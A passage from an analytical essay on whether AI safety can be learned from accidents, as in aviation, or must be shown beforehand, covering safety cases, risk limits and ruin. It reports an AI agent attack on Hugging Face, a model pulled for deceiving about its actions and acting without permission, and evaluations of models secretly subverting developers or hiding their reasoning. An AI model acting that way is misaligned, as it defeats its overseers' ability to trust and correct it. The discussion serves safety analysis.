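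A long record and a stable design are enough to predict that the next airliner will be about as reliable as the last. To make it more reliable, engineers must also study failures. A stable design helps with this too, because the lessons are often very specific. Engineers might learn how metal cracks around one pattern of rivets, with one manufacturing flaw, in damp and salty air, and they can't use that knowledge if the next aircraft has no such rivets.

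An airliner can have a good safety record and still benefit from many accidents, because most of them happened to earlier versions of nearly the same machine.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, broke with that tradition. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and unusual landing gear, and it flew faster and higher than other airliners. It entered service in 1976, and its record looked excellent until July 2000, when one crashed after taking off from Paris in the first fatal Concorde accident. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in total, so one crash gives a rate of 20 per million flights, far worse than that of ordinary jets. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety. With so few flights, a single crash is weak evidence for any exact rate, and the 24 years without a fatal accident were also weak evidence that the aircraft was safe.

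### Why he thinks reactors are different

Nuclear regulators use much the same official method as aviation regulators. Downer thinks they have to depend on it because they lack the operating record that makes it unnecessary for airliners. There were only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been about a tenth of the hours needed to confirm the reliability regulators require.

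Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water under pressure, others heavy water or gas, and builders adapt even the same model to local earthquake and flood risks. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts pointed out that reactors elsewhere had different designs. Downer replies that if we can learn little about other plants from an accident at one, we can also learn little about them from its years without an accident.

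He also thinks reactors are probably less reliable than official estimates imply, because engineers have had fewer chances to discover their mistakes. He cites estimates that serious meltdowns have historically occurred once every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation. With 400 reactors running, that would be one every three to nine years. He wants governments to plan seriously for meltdowns, including large evacuations, and to reconsider placing several reactors on one site. He leaves open whether nuclear power is worth having. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) extends the same doubts to other technologies, including deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence.

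### What can be said against him

Newer aircraft designs have been much safer than older ones, which seems to count against the view that safety comes from slow change. Airbus divides jets into four generations by their technology. In the latest ten-year averages for each, the fatal accident rate was 2.45 per million flights for the first generation, 1.11 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. The fourth generation introduced fly-by-wire, which allowed computers to stop pilots from flying outside safe limits. Airbus credits it with much of a 91 per cent fall in the rate of fatal accidents in which pilots lost control.

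Part of this difference reflects better airports, training and air traffic control, since the first two generations flew mostly in earlier decades. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because they flew during the same ten years, although older jets may more often belong to poorer airlines. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, as its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Even so, some large changes seem to have made flying safer. Downer can reply that manufacturers introduced them slowly and kept most of the old design. Design stability is then a matter of degree, and it is hard to say beforehand how much change is too much. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, was a revision of a 1960s design, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months.

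Downer's case against reactors also concerns how often they fail, but safety depends too on how much harm each failure does. A meltdown inside a strong containment building may release little radiation, so a reactor that melts down more often than its designers predicted could still be safe. Fukushima shows that containment can fail, but not every meltdown is equally serious.

A nuclear engineer could also treat Downer's argument as advice and build many copies of one small reactor, keep the design nearly fixed, and share every fault report. Downer accepts that the industry already learns some general lessons, such as not putting all backup generators underground. Standard reactors would make the lessons more useful, but building up an operating record anything like that of airliners would still take a long time.

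These replies don't refute the strongest part of Downer's argument, which is that engineers can't establish extremely low failure rates for a new kind of machine from tests and calculations alone. Aviation's success therefore gives little reason to trust a similar forecast about a machine with no comparable history. This doesn't mean that the machine is dangerous, and tests may be able to show that it meets a less demanding target.

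### LeCun's turbojet

In a 2023 TIME interview, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI with jet aircraft. Some people fear that the first superintelligent system, one far more capable than humans, would escape control as soon as someone switched it on. LeCun said this was like imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. In reality, it took decades of careful engineering to make airliners very safe. He said that designing a turbojet that doesn't explode takes real expertise, while anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for one to explode.

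LeCun is right that a list of possible failures does not show that engineers cannot prevent them. He also said it was too early to declare a superintelligent system unsafe because nobody yet had a good design for one, but by the same reasoning it was too early to declare one safe. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that made flying safe.

His own proposal was to build in objectives that a system could not violate while carrying out a task. If that works, the system would be safe by design, and nobody would have to wait for accidents. But someone would have to show that the system could not violate those objectives in any situation that matters, and Downer thinks tests and calculations cannot show this for a new kind of machine.

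In the same interview, LeCun compared AI with the printing press, which also helped people spread falsehoods but brought such large benefits that society might want to live with the risks. He conceded that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off", but he thought that belief was "a big jump" and that current AI posed no such risk. His case therefore depends on the factual claim that no early AI failure would be final, because engineers can learn from failures and fine-tune the technology over decades only if that claim is true.

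LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he called the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated" and compared restricting access to AI for security reasons with restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He also said that human-level AI would not arrive within two or three years, and that systems that can deal with the physical world would require another revolution.

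Slow progress would leave more time for repair. But if the most capable systems will be of a new kind, people will learn less about them from experience with today's chatbots, much as they could learn little about Concorde from the record of ordinary jets. LeCun also wants countries and companies to share open models that anyone can adapt. Open software is often well maintained because many people can find and fix its faults. But once people have copied a model onto their own machines, nobody can reliably recall it the way a regulator can ground a fleet of airliners.

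### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller account of why there should be time to adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy. They expect this to take decades because, even when researchers invent new methods quickly, companies still have to turn them into products and organisations have to change how they work.

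They think people adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of statistical predictions about individuals, such as whether someone is likely to commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most relied on simple techniques that were decades old, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation. They give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

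Driverless cars show how caution slows learning. Developers put cars on the road, collected data and improved the software, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. This slower expansion also meant early faults endangered fewer people.

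For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. One of their examples of adaptation is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply. A circuit breaker can limit the damage from the next crash even if that crash has a different cause. This is an advantage over safety measures that work only if engineers have predicted the failure.

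Narayanan and Kapoor also think drastic measures designed to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. But they describe their forecast as the median outcome, which gives little information about rare disasters. For example, the hypothetical technology B kills nobody in a median year, even though it could kill everyone.

They also think the risks come mainly from using AI products, and much less from developing the models. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against this, because it came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented it. Resilience could still have helped, since better defences at Hugging Face would have protected it from human hackers as well.

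### Releasing models step by step

AI companies often release a model gradually to learn from its use. They may start with their own staff and outside testers, then admit some customers, and widen access if nothing serious goes wrong. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It published the smallest version in February and larger ones over the following months, and held back the full model until November while it looked for signs of misuse.

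The main argument for this practice is that users find faults that developers miss. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, began making threats and declarations of love in long conversations. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay observes that the developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Microsoft limited their length within days. It could make the change for every user at once, which is much faster than repairing aircraft, because an airline has to take each one out of service to replace a part.

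Gradual release also keeps designs more stable than occasional huge releases would, because each model differs less from the one before. But a small change in how a model is built can greatly change what it can do. Years of experience with chatbots that only answer questions provide little evidence about agents that can run programs and break into other computers. And gradual release provides no evidence about a model until it leaves the laboratory, while a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous before then.

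### Altman at Dreamforce

Altman made his comparison with aviation at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September 2026. Discussing the Hugging Face attack and other AI accidents, he said that some accidents were unavoidable with a new technology and that the industry would "learn as much as we can and react from each one". He also wanted AI companies to have a "great culture of transparent reporting", according to the Financial Express.

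He later clarified that he had not meant to equate the Hugging Face attack with a plane crash, which he called much worse. His point was that if companies learn quickly from small accidents, "maybe we can avoid ever getting those kinds of stakes". This is a better argument than the original comparison because it relies on aviation's use of near misses to prevent crashes, so nobody has to accept a series of disasters. But it works only if the small accidents reveal the causes of the large ones. A developer whose model deletes a customer's files by mistake may learn little from that about a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

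Altman also said that the world should trust AI companies to do the right thing. Aviation safety depends much less on trust, because outsiders investigate crashes and regulators can force manufacturers to act. At the same conference, Dario Amodei wanted companies to examine their own records and then organise the industry around common standards. ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for new laws and said that companies should not release products whose safety they doubt. None of the three described outside investigations like those that follow plane crashes.

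### What the aviation mechanism depended on

Aviation did not become safe through use alone. The repairs depended on several conditions:

- A crash usually destroyed one aircraft. The industry survived, and so did the people who could find the fault and everyone who would fly on the repaired fleet.
- Failures were frequent and varied enough to reveal mistakes that nobody had predicted.
- Investigators could usually find the cause. They had wreckage and, later, flight recorders, and in the Comet's case a nearly identical aircraft that they could test to destruction.
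- The investigators were independent of the manufacturer, and governments had a duty to publish what they found.
- Regulators could ground every aircraft of a type or require the same repair on all of them.
- Crews could report their mistakes without ruining their careers.
- New designs stayed close to old ones and made millions of flights, so earlier lessons still applied and engineers could check whether the repairs had worked.
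- Manufacturers lost business when their aircraft seemed unreliable. Downer thinks this is why they were willing to delay innovations that would have saved their customers money.
- The public went on flying through several decades in which the risk was much higher than it is now.

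## The view that safety must be shown separately, before use

A new type of airliner has no accident record for its first passengers to rely on. Before letting it carry passengers, regulators decide how much risk to allow and require the manufacturer to produce evidence that the aircraft stays within that limit. The evidence must address how the aircraft might fail, and the number of people who want to fly in it does not count.

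People who hold this view accept that benefits matter. A reactor that supplies a tenth of a country's electricity may justify more risk than one that supplies a hundredth. But its output doesn't show how likely its core is to melt, so anyone weighing the electricity against the danger must assess the danger separately. It helps to do this before the country depends on the reactor, because after that, a regulator who discovers a fault has to choose between tolerating it and cutting the power supply.

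### One failure in a billion flight hours

The strictest well-known limit comes from civil aviation. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would prevent an airliner from continuing its flight and landing safely. American regulators want each such condition to be so unlikely that nobody expects it even once in the working life of all the aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, turn this into a number. All the aircraft of a modern type together make up to a billion flights, which last about 90 minutes on average, or 1.5 billion hours in total. The failure rate must therefore be no higher than about

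1 / 1,500,000,000 per hour

which engineers round to one in a billion flight hours.

European regulators explain the same figure differently. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted system faults in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred possible system failures that could destroy it, and allowed each an equal share of about one accident per billion flight hours.

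The limit applies to each dangerous failure of the aircraft's systems, so the crash rate can be much higher. Airbus's figure for the latest generation of jets, 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, equals about 27 per billion flight hours if flights last 90 minutes. Manufacturers may still have stayed within the limit, because crashes also result from bad weather, poor maintenance and crew mistakes.

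As Downer points out, nobody can measure such a low failure rate by testing before an aircraft enters service. Engineers instead have to argue that the design meets the target, and the true rate may be far higher if they have overlooked something.

### Where British regulators let usefulness count

Britain's Health and Safety Executive worked out a different kind of limit for nuclear power stations in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, and later extended it to other industries. It starts from one person's chance of being killed in a year and divides the possible risks into three bands. For members of the public living near a large plant, the usual guidelines are:

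| Band | Chance of death per person per year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep it there |

For workers, the upper line is 1 in 1,000.

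In the middle band, British law lets an operator weigh cost against further safety, but the operator can refuse a safety measure only if it would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000, and a new cooling system would halve it. Over 40 years the system would prevent 0.4 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, this benefit is worth £800,000. The operator would still have to install the system if it cost £1 million, but probably not if it cost £50 million.

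A technology's usefulness affects the cost of reducing its risk. If the only way to halve the risk were to run the plant at half power, the lost electricity would count as part of the cost, and the operator of a more valuable plant would have a better reason to refuse. But the plant's value would not lower the estimated risk, and it would not normally excuse a risk in the top band. Under Starr's rule, by contrast, the acceptable risk keeps rising with the benefit.

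These bands do not suit every danger. The hypothetical technology B could kill everyone at once, but it would count as broadly acceptable because each person's chance of dying from it is 1 in 8 million a year. B would also meet the Health and Safety Executive's separate guideline for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance of happening is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Regulators wrote both limits for industrial sites, where even the worst accident leaves most of the country unharmed.

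### What a safety case contains

A limit is useful only if someone can show that a system meets it. In many dangerous industries, the developer does this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Smaller claims support the main one, and each rests on still smaller claims or on evidence such as test results.

Engineers begin by listing hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm. They then try to remove or control each one, which often creates new hazards. For instance, if they add sprinklers because the electronics might catch fire, they must then ask what happens if the sprinklers fail or go off by mistake. They repeat the process until the list stops growing.

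Some safety arguments are much stronger than others. People sometimes fear that a civil reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. An engineer could calculate that the core is very unlikely to melt into a shape that would allow this, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, prefer the argument that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material to explode that way in any shape.

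For AI, a recent outside assessment of OpenAI's models gives an idea of what a safety case might look like. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, which are roughly these:

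- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Models do not try it even when testers work hard to provoke them.
- Models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model planned it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

In a safety case, these claims could support the main claim that OpenAI's staff can use a model at work without it secretly undermining them. Training records would be evidence for the first claim, and logs of the model's past work would be evidence for the third.

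A reviewer would then look for ways in which all four claims could be true and the main claim still false. For example, perhaps no model has yet had an opportunity worth taking. The claims also depend on one another. A model that could hide its reasoning might behave well whenever it noticed a test, so clean test results would mean little unless the fourth claim were true. Bloomfield and Rushby call a specific doubt like this a defeater, and they want developers to record every one and either answer it or openly accept the remaining risk.

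Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish measurements from the conclusions people want to draw from them. Developers might run 10,000 tests and see no subversion, but to conclude that the model will not subvert them next year, they need a theory of why its behaviour in the tests should carry over to new situations. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation lacks such theories.

### How safety cases go wrong

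A safety case can be sound and still address the wrong danger. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern airliner has crashed because its builders failed to meet the specification. The mistakes came earlier, mostly in deciding what the aircraft had to be safe against. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The designers had not dealt properly with that possibility, so checking the software against its specification would not have helped.

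Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that AI companies make a similar mistake. They argue that the companies concentrate on malicious people using very powerful future systems and give too little attention to ordinary harm on a huge scale, such as mediocre systems doing important jobs badly. They also warn against drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. Even a careful safety case that covered only the products OpenAI sells, for example, would have missed the unreleased model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

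Bloomfield and Rushby's second worry is that the methods are too weak. Engineers understand how ordinary flight software works, but nobody understands a large neural network in as much detail, so AI developers mostly rely on tests and on deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. When these reveal a problem, developers usually train the same model further, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

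The people who write a safety case also tend to want it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but in his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They relied on that record in place of the evidence they were supposed to gather.

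### No agreed limit for AI

AI has no numerical safety standard like aviation's one in a billion. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that none of the main regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, gives a number for acceptable risk or a technical method for checking whether a system meets one. Companies' own rules are also vague. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, a phrase that does not specify how much risk may remain. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily "until shared safety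 bars are established".

Without a fixed limit, developers often rely on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to some baseline, such as the products already on the market. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not increase.

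The argument that a new system adds little danger because similar ones already exist makes sense for some dangers, but less sense for accidents. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second such model adds little danger. But suppose that two systems each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping human control in a given year. The chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 in 1,000, so the second adds about as much danger as the first.

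Critics also object that judging releases by their marginal risk lets standards drift, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model is 10 per cent riskier than the last, each developer can truthfully say it has added only a little risk, yet after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. A fixed limit on risk would eventually stop the increase. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn more generally that emerging AI practices often depart from established risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria before analysing the risk.

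### Certifying a failure rate by statistics

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether a particular system meets that standard. The company that wants to sell the system would not decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders could repeat the test because it doesn't require access to the system's internal workings.

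Levy and Perl apply the method to an automatic braking system. To test an image recognition system of this kind, a tester would start with an image that the system classifies correctly, make many small random changes to it, and record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. The tester then fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses it to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. On small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, where researchers could also calculate the exact figure, the estimates were off by less than 1 per cent.

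Very low failure rates are much harder to certify. To extend the result from single images to a whole category, the method averages over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average from a random sample is likely to be from the truth. For 95 per cent confidence that the error is no larger than t, the inequality requires about

n = 1.84 / t²

samples. An error of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.8 million samples, but an error of at most 1 in a billion takes about 1.8 billion billion. Tests designed for systems that never fail need fewer, but still billions. The bell curve is also a shaky guide to very rare failures, because they lie in the tail of the distribution, where there is little data to check its shape.

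The method covers random faults but not deliberate attacks. It suits a braking system, which has few possible responses, better than an agent that can write and run its own programs. For dangers that spread through society, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers map each path from hazard to harm and estimate its likelihood and severity. Independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with a limit set in advance. The paper argues that safety cases should draw on such estimates, because a safety case alone doesn't show how likely or severe the harm would be.

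### Reviews and auditors in late 2026

Some companies have begun to require evidence of safety before use, although they still decide for themselves how much is enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident of the model's behaviour. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI says that safety cases and other new requirements have slowed its releases.

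Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that, in tests, the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. The cancellation suggests that OpenAI's internal standards can stop a launch. But it is not a clear case of safety overriding usefulness, because Altman said that the model would not have been good for users.

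On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

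The accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two auditors could therefore approve models that differ greatly in risk.

What an auditor's approval means also depends on how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company chooses to provide, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. When the paper was written in January, the best existing practice reached only the first level, and the top two were not yet feasible. OpenAI's new assessors will see some source code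 and training data, but Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed making some of this compulsory. He compared advanced models to airliners and called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He added that future systems may be more like nuclear materials than airliners and may need stricter rules.

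In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was persuaded because AI was beginning to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would continue training models but take the time to make them safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had.

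Amodei expects enormous benefits from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He treats these benefits as a reason to build AI, but does not argue that they justify haste. He treats the danger as a separate matter that needs its own evidence.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that carelessness makes AI more dangerous, but complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that good practice can make the risks very small. This criticism is fair by the standards of a safety case. Extra time is useful only if someone finds convincing evidence in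 that time, and Amodei's proposals include no failure rate that would count as safe enough.

### Does the demand for evidence amount to a ban?

The developer of a new kind of system may reply that no one can produce such evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts much of this. AI has no long-run accident statistics and no settled list of the ways it can fail, and people can use a general-purpose system in so many ways that no finite set of tests could establish its safety. If developers must prove a failure rate of one in a billion before release, they will release nothing, including systems that would save lives.

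But the rule doesn't require the same evidence for everything. Navaie treats aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as an analogy, and takes from it only the principle that evidence should be stronger when failures would be more severe or harder to reverse. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale, which they call speculative. Weak assurance might support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and strong assurance 1 in a billion, while a risk to human existence might require 1 in a trillion. A program that suggests film titles would need hardly any evidence. Medicine already works in a similar way, since regulators approve many drugs even though clinical trials cannot cover every kind of patient.

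Developers can also gather evidence in stages. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for as long again. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no serious faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that they can expect about ten times as many trouble-free hours as they have already seen. So 10,000 trouble-free hours of testing could justify 100,000 hours of use, perhaps a small fleet's first year, and that year could justify a larger fleet. Early users bear more risk per hour than later ones, but always within the limit.

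Bloomfield and Rushby recognise a weak point in this reply. The tenfold gain depends on understanding the design, and they think nobody understands a neural network well enough. They propose putting less trust in the network. If an AI system runs a chemical plant, for example, a simple device could shut the plant down whenever the pressure gets too high. The engineers would then have to show that the device works, which they know how to do, and would need to assume much less about the AI.

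A guard like this works well when a few measurements reveal the danger. It is much harder to design one for an agent that reads email, writes software and talks to strangers, because no measurement shows when its behaviour has become dangerous. Developers can still limit what such an agent can access, as OpenAI does when it cuts off the internet during training, but every restriction makes the agent less useful.

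These replies fail for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. Gradual use helps only if people can survive the failures it reveals, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that plans for recovery do not directly apply to existential risks. If no guard can contain the system either, the rule does amount to a ban until someone finds better evidence. Its defenders can accept this, because being unable to measure a danger does not make it smaller, and it seems fairer to make the developer wait than to make everyone else bear an unknown risk.

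The harder problem is that a ban may not bind every company. If a careful company waits, a less careful one may release a similar system first, perhaps in a country without a ban. The careful company can then argue that its own system would make the world safer than the alternative. That may be true, but it is the same marginal-risk argument that every other company can make.

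## The view that some failures allow no second try

After an air crash, regulators and engineers can correct their mistakes, and the fourth camp thinks this is a large part of what makes air crashes tolerable. But some failures might end humanity, and the technology's earlier usefulness would then be no help, because nobody would be left to correct the fault or enjoy the benefits.

Someone could accept all this and still think that a large enough benefit justifies a tiny chance of extinction. Economists have tried to calculate how small that chance would have to be. The fourth camp mostly distrusts such calculations, partly because small risks add up over time.

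### How small risks add up

Suppose a technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. The chance of surviving one year is 0.999, the chance of surviving two is 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. If the yearly chance is p and never changes, the chance of disaster at some point in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of ruin is 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of being ruined at some point is about 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Anyone who accepts the risk this year because it is small has the same reason to accept it next year. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, conclude that a society that keeps taking small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined. They would therefore treat any real risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

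That goes too far for very small risks. The hypothetical technology B has a 1 in 8 million chance of causing disaster each year. Over a century, that chance is only about 1 in 80,000, and it would reach 50% after about 5.5 million years.

The formula also assumes that the risk never falls. If a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent halved every ten years, as the risk of flying roughly has, the total chance of disaster would stay below 2 per cent however long people used the technology. But flying became safer partly because investigators studied crashes, and nobody could study this disaster afterwards. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain how people would learn to reduce it.

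### One gambler and many

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, also argues that averages mislead people about ruin. Suppose a bet has a 99 per cent chance of increasing a gambler's fortune by 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of wiping it out. The average gain is almost 4 per cent, since 0.99 × 1.05 is 1.0395. If a very large number of gamblers each stake everything on this bet 500 times, their average fortune grows to about 260 million times its original size. Yet only about 1 in 150 of them has any money left, and the average is high because those few are extremely rich.

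Someone with a small share in every gambler's winnings could reasonably go by the average, but a single gambler can't, because he must stop when his own fortune is gone. Aviation is like the first case. When one aircraft crashes the others keep flying, so it makes sense to compare the benefits of all flights with the deaths in a few. Extinction is like the second case, because no one would be left to carry on.

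In *Taleb's Curious Views On Probability*, the statistician William Briggs replies that everybody knows one gambler can go broke while others still have money, and he doubts that investors often confuse the risk to one gambler with the risk to a group. He may be right about investors, but people who defend a potentially ruinous technology by pointing to aviation do make this mistake. They apply reasoning that suits many separate aircraft to a single risk that everyone shares.

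Taleb and his co-authors go further and treat permanent destruction as infinite harm, because they measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that people should not weigh harms against benefits for risks of this kind, and that whoever proposes the activity should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

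They apply this rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. They would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from a meltdown is local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread uncontrollably. The NESS (2014), an American sceptics' group, called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and "biologically naive".

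### Does everything carry some chance of ruin?

A common reply to Taleb is that nothing is completely safe. According to Econlib's *Risk and Safety*, each of us has roughly a one in a million chance of dying in any given hour, and we still cross roads. Taleb and his co-authors have a good answer. A pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment doesn't cause everyone else to do the same, and others may even become more careful. The death is a disaster for that person, but the rest of humanity can go on.

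A harder objection is that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends in global disaster. Nobody can prove that the chance is exactly zero. Taleb and colleagues answer that life has survived trillions of small disturbances in nature over 3 billion years, so the chance is practically zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as with technology B, only survivors can examine the record, though the chance is surely minute.

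Treating ruin as an infinite loss makes even a minute chance of it infinitely bad. But if Taleb may ignore the danger of scratching his nose, then some chances of ruin are small enough to accept. The calculation can't show how small, because it makes a 1 in 2 chance of extinction no worse than a 1 in a trillion chance. It would also give infinite value to anything that might prevent an extinction, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, even if that system carried some chance of ruin itself.

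The argument is more convincing if it doesn't treat the loss from extinction as infinite. The loss can be finite but far larger than that of any ordinary disaster, and the acceptable chance of extinction is then very small but not zero. Taleb and his co-authors are also right that doubt about the forecasts is no reason to be less cautious. If an engineer puts the chance of ruin at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that her model is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000.

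### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had a different reason for abandoning some technologies. He argued that certain systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

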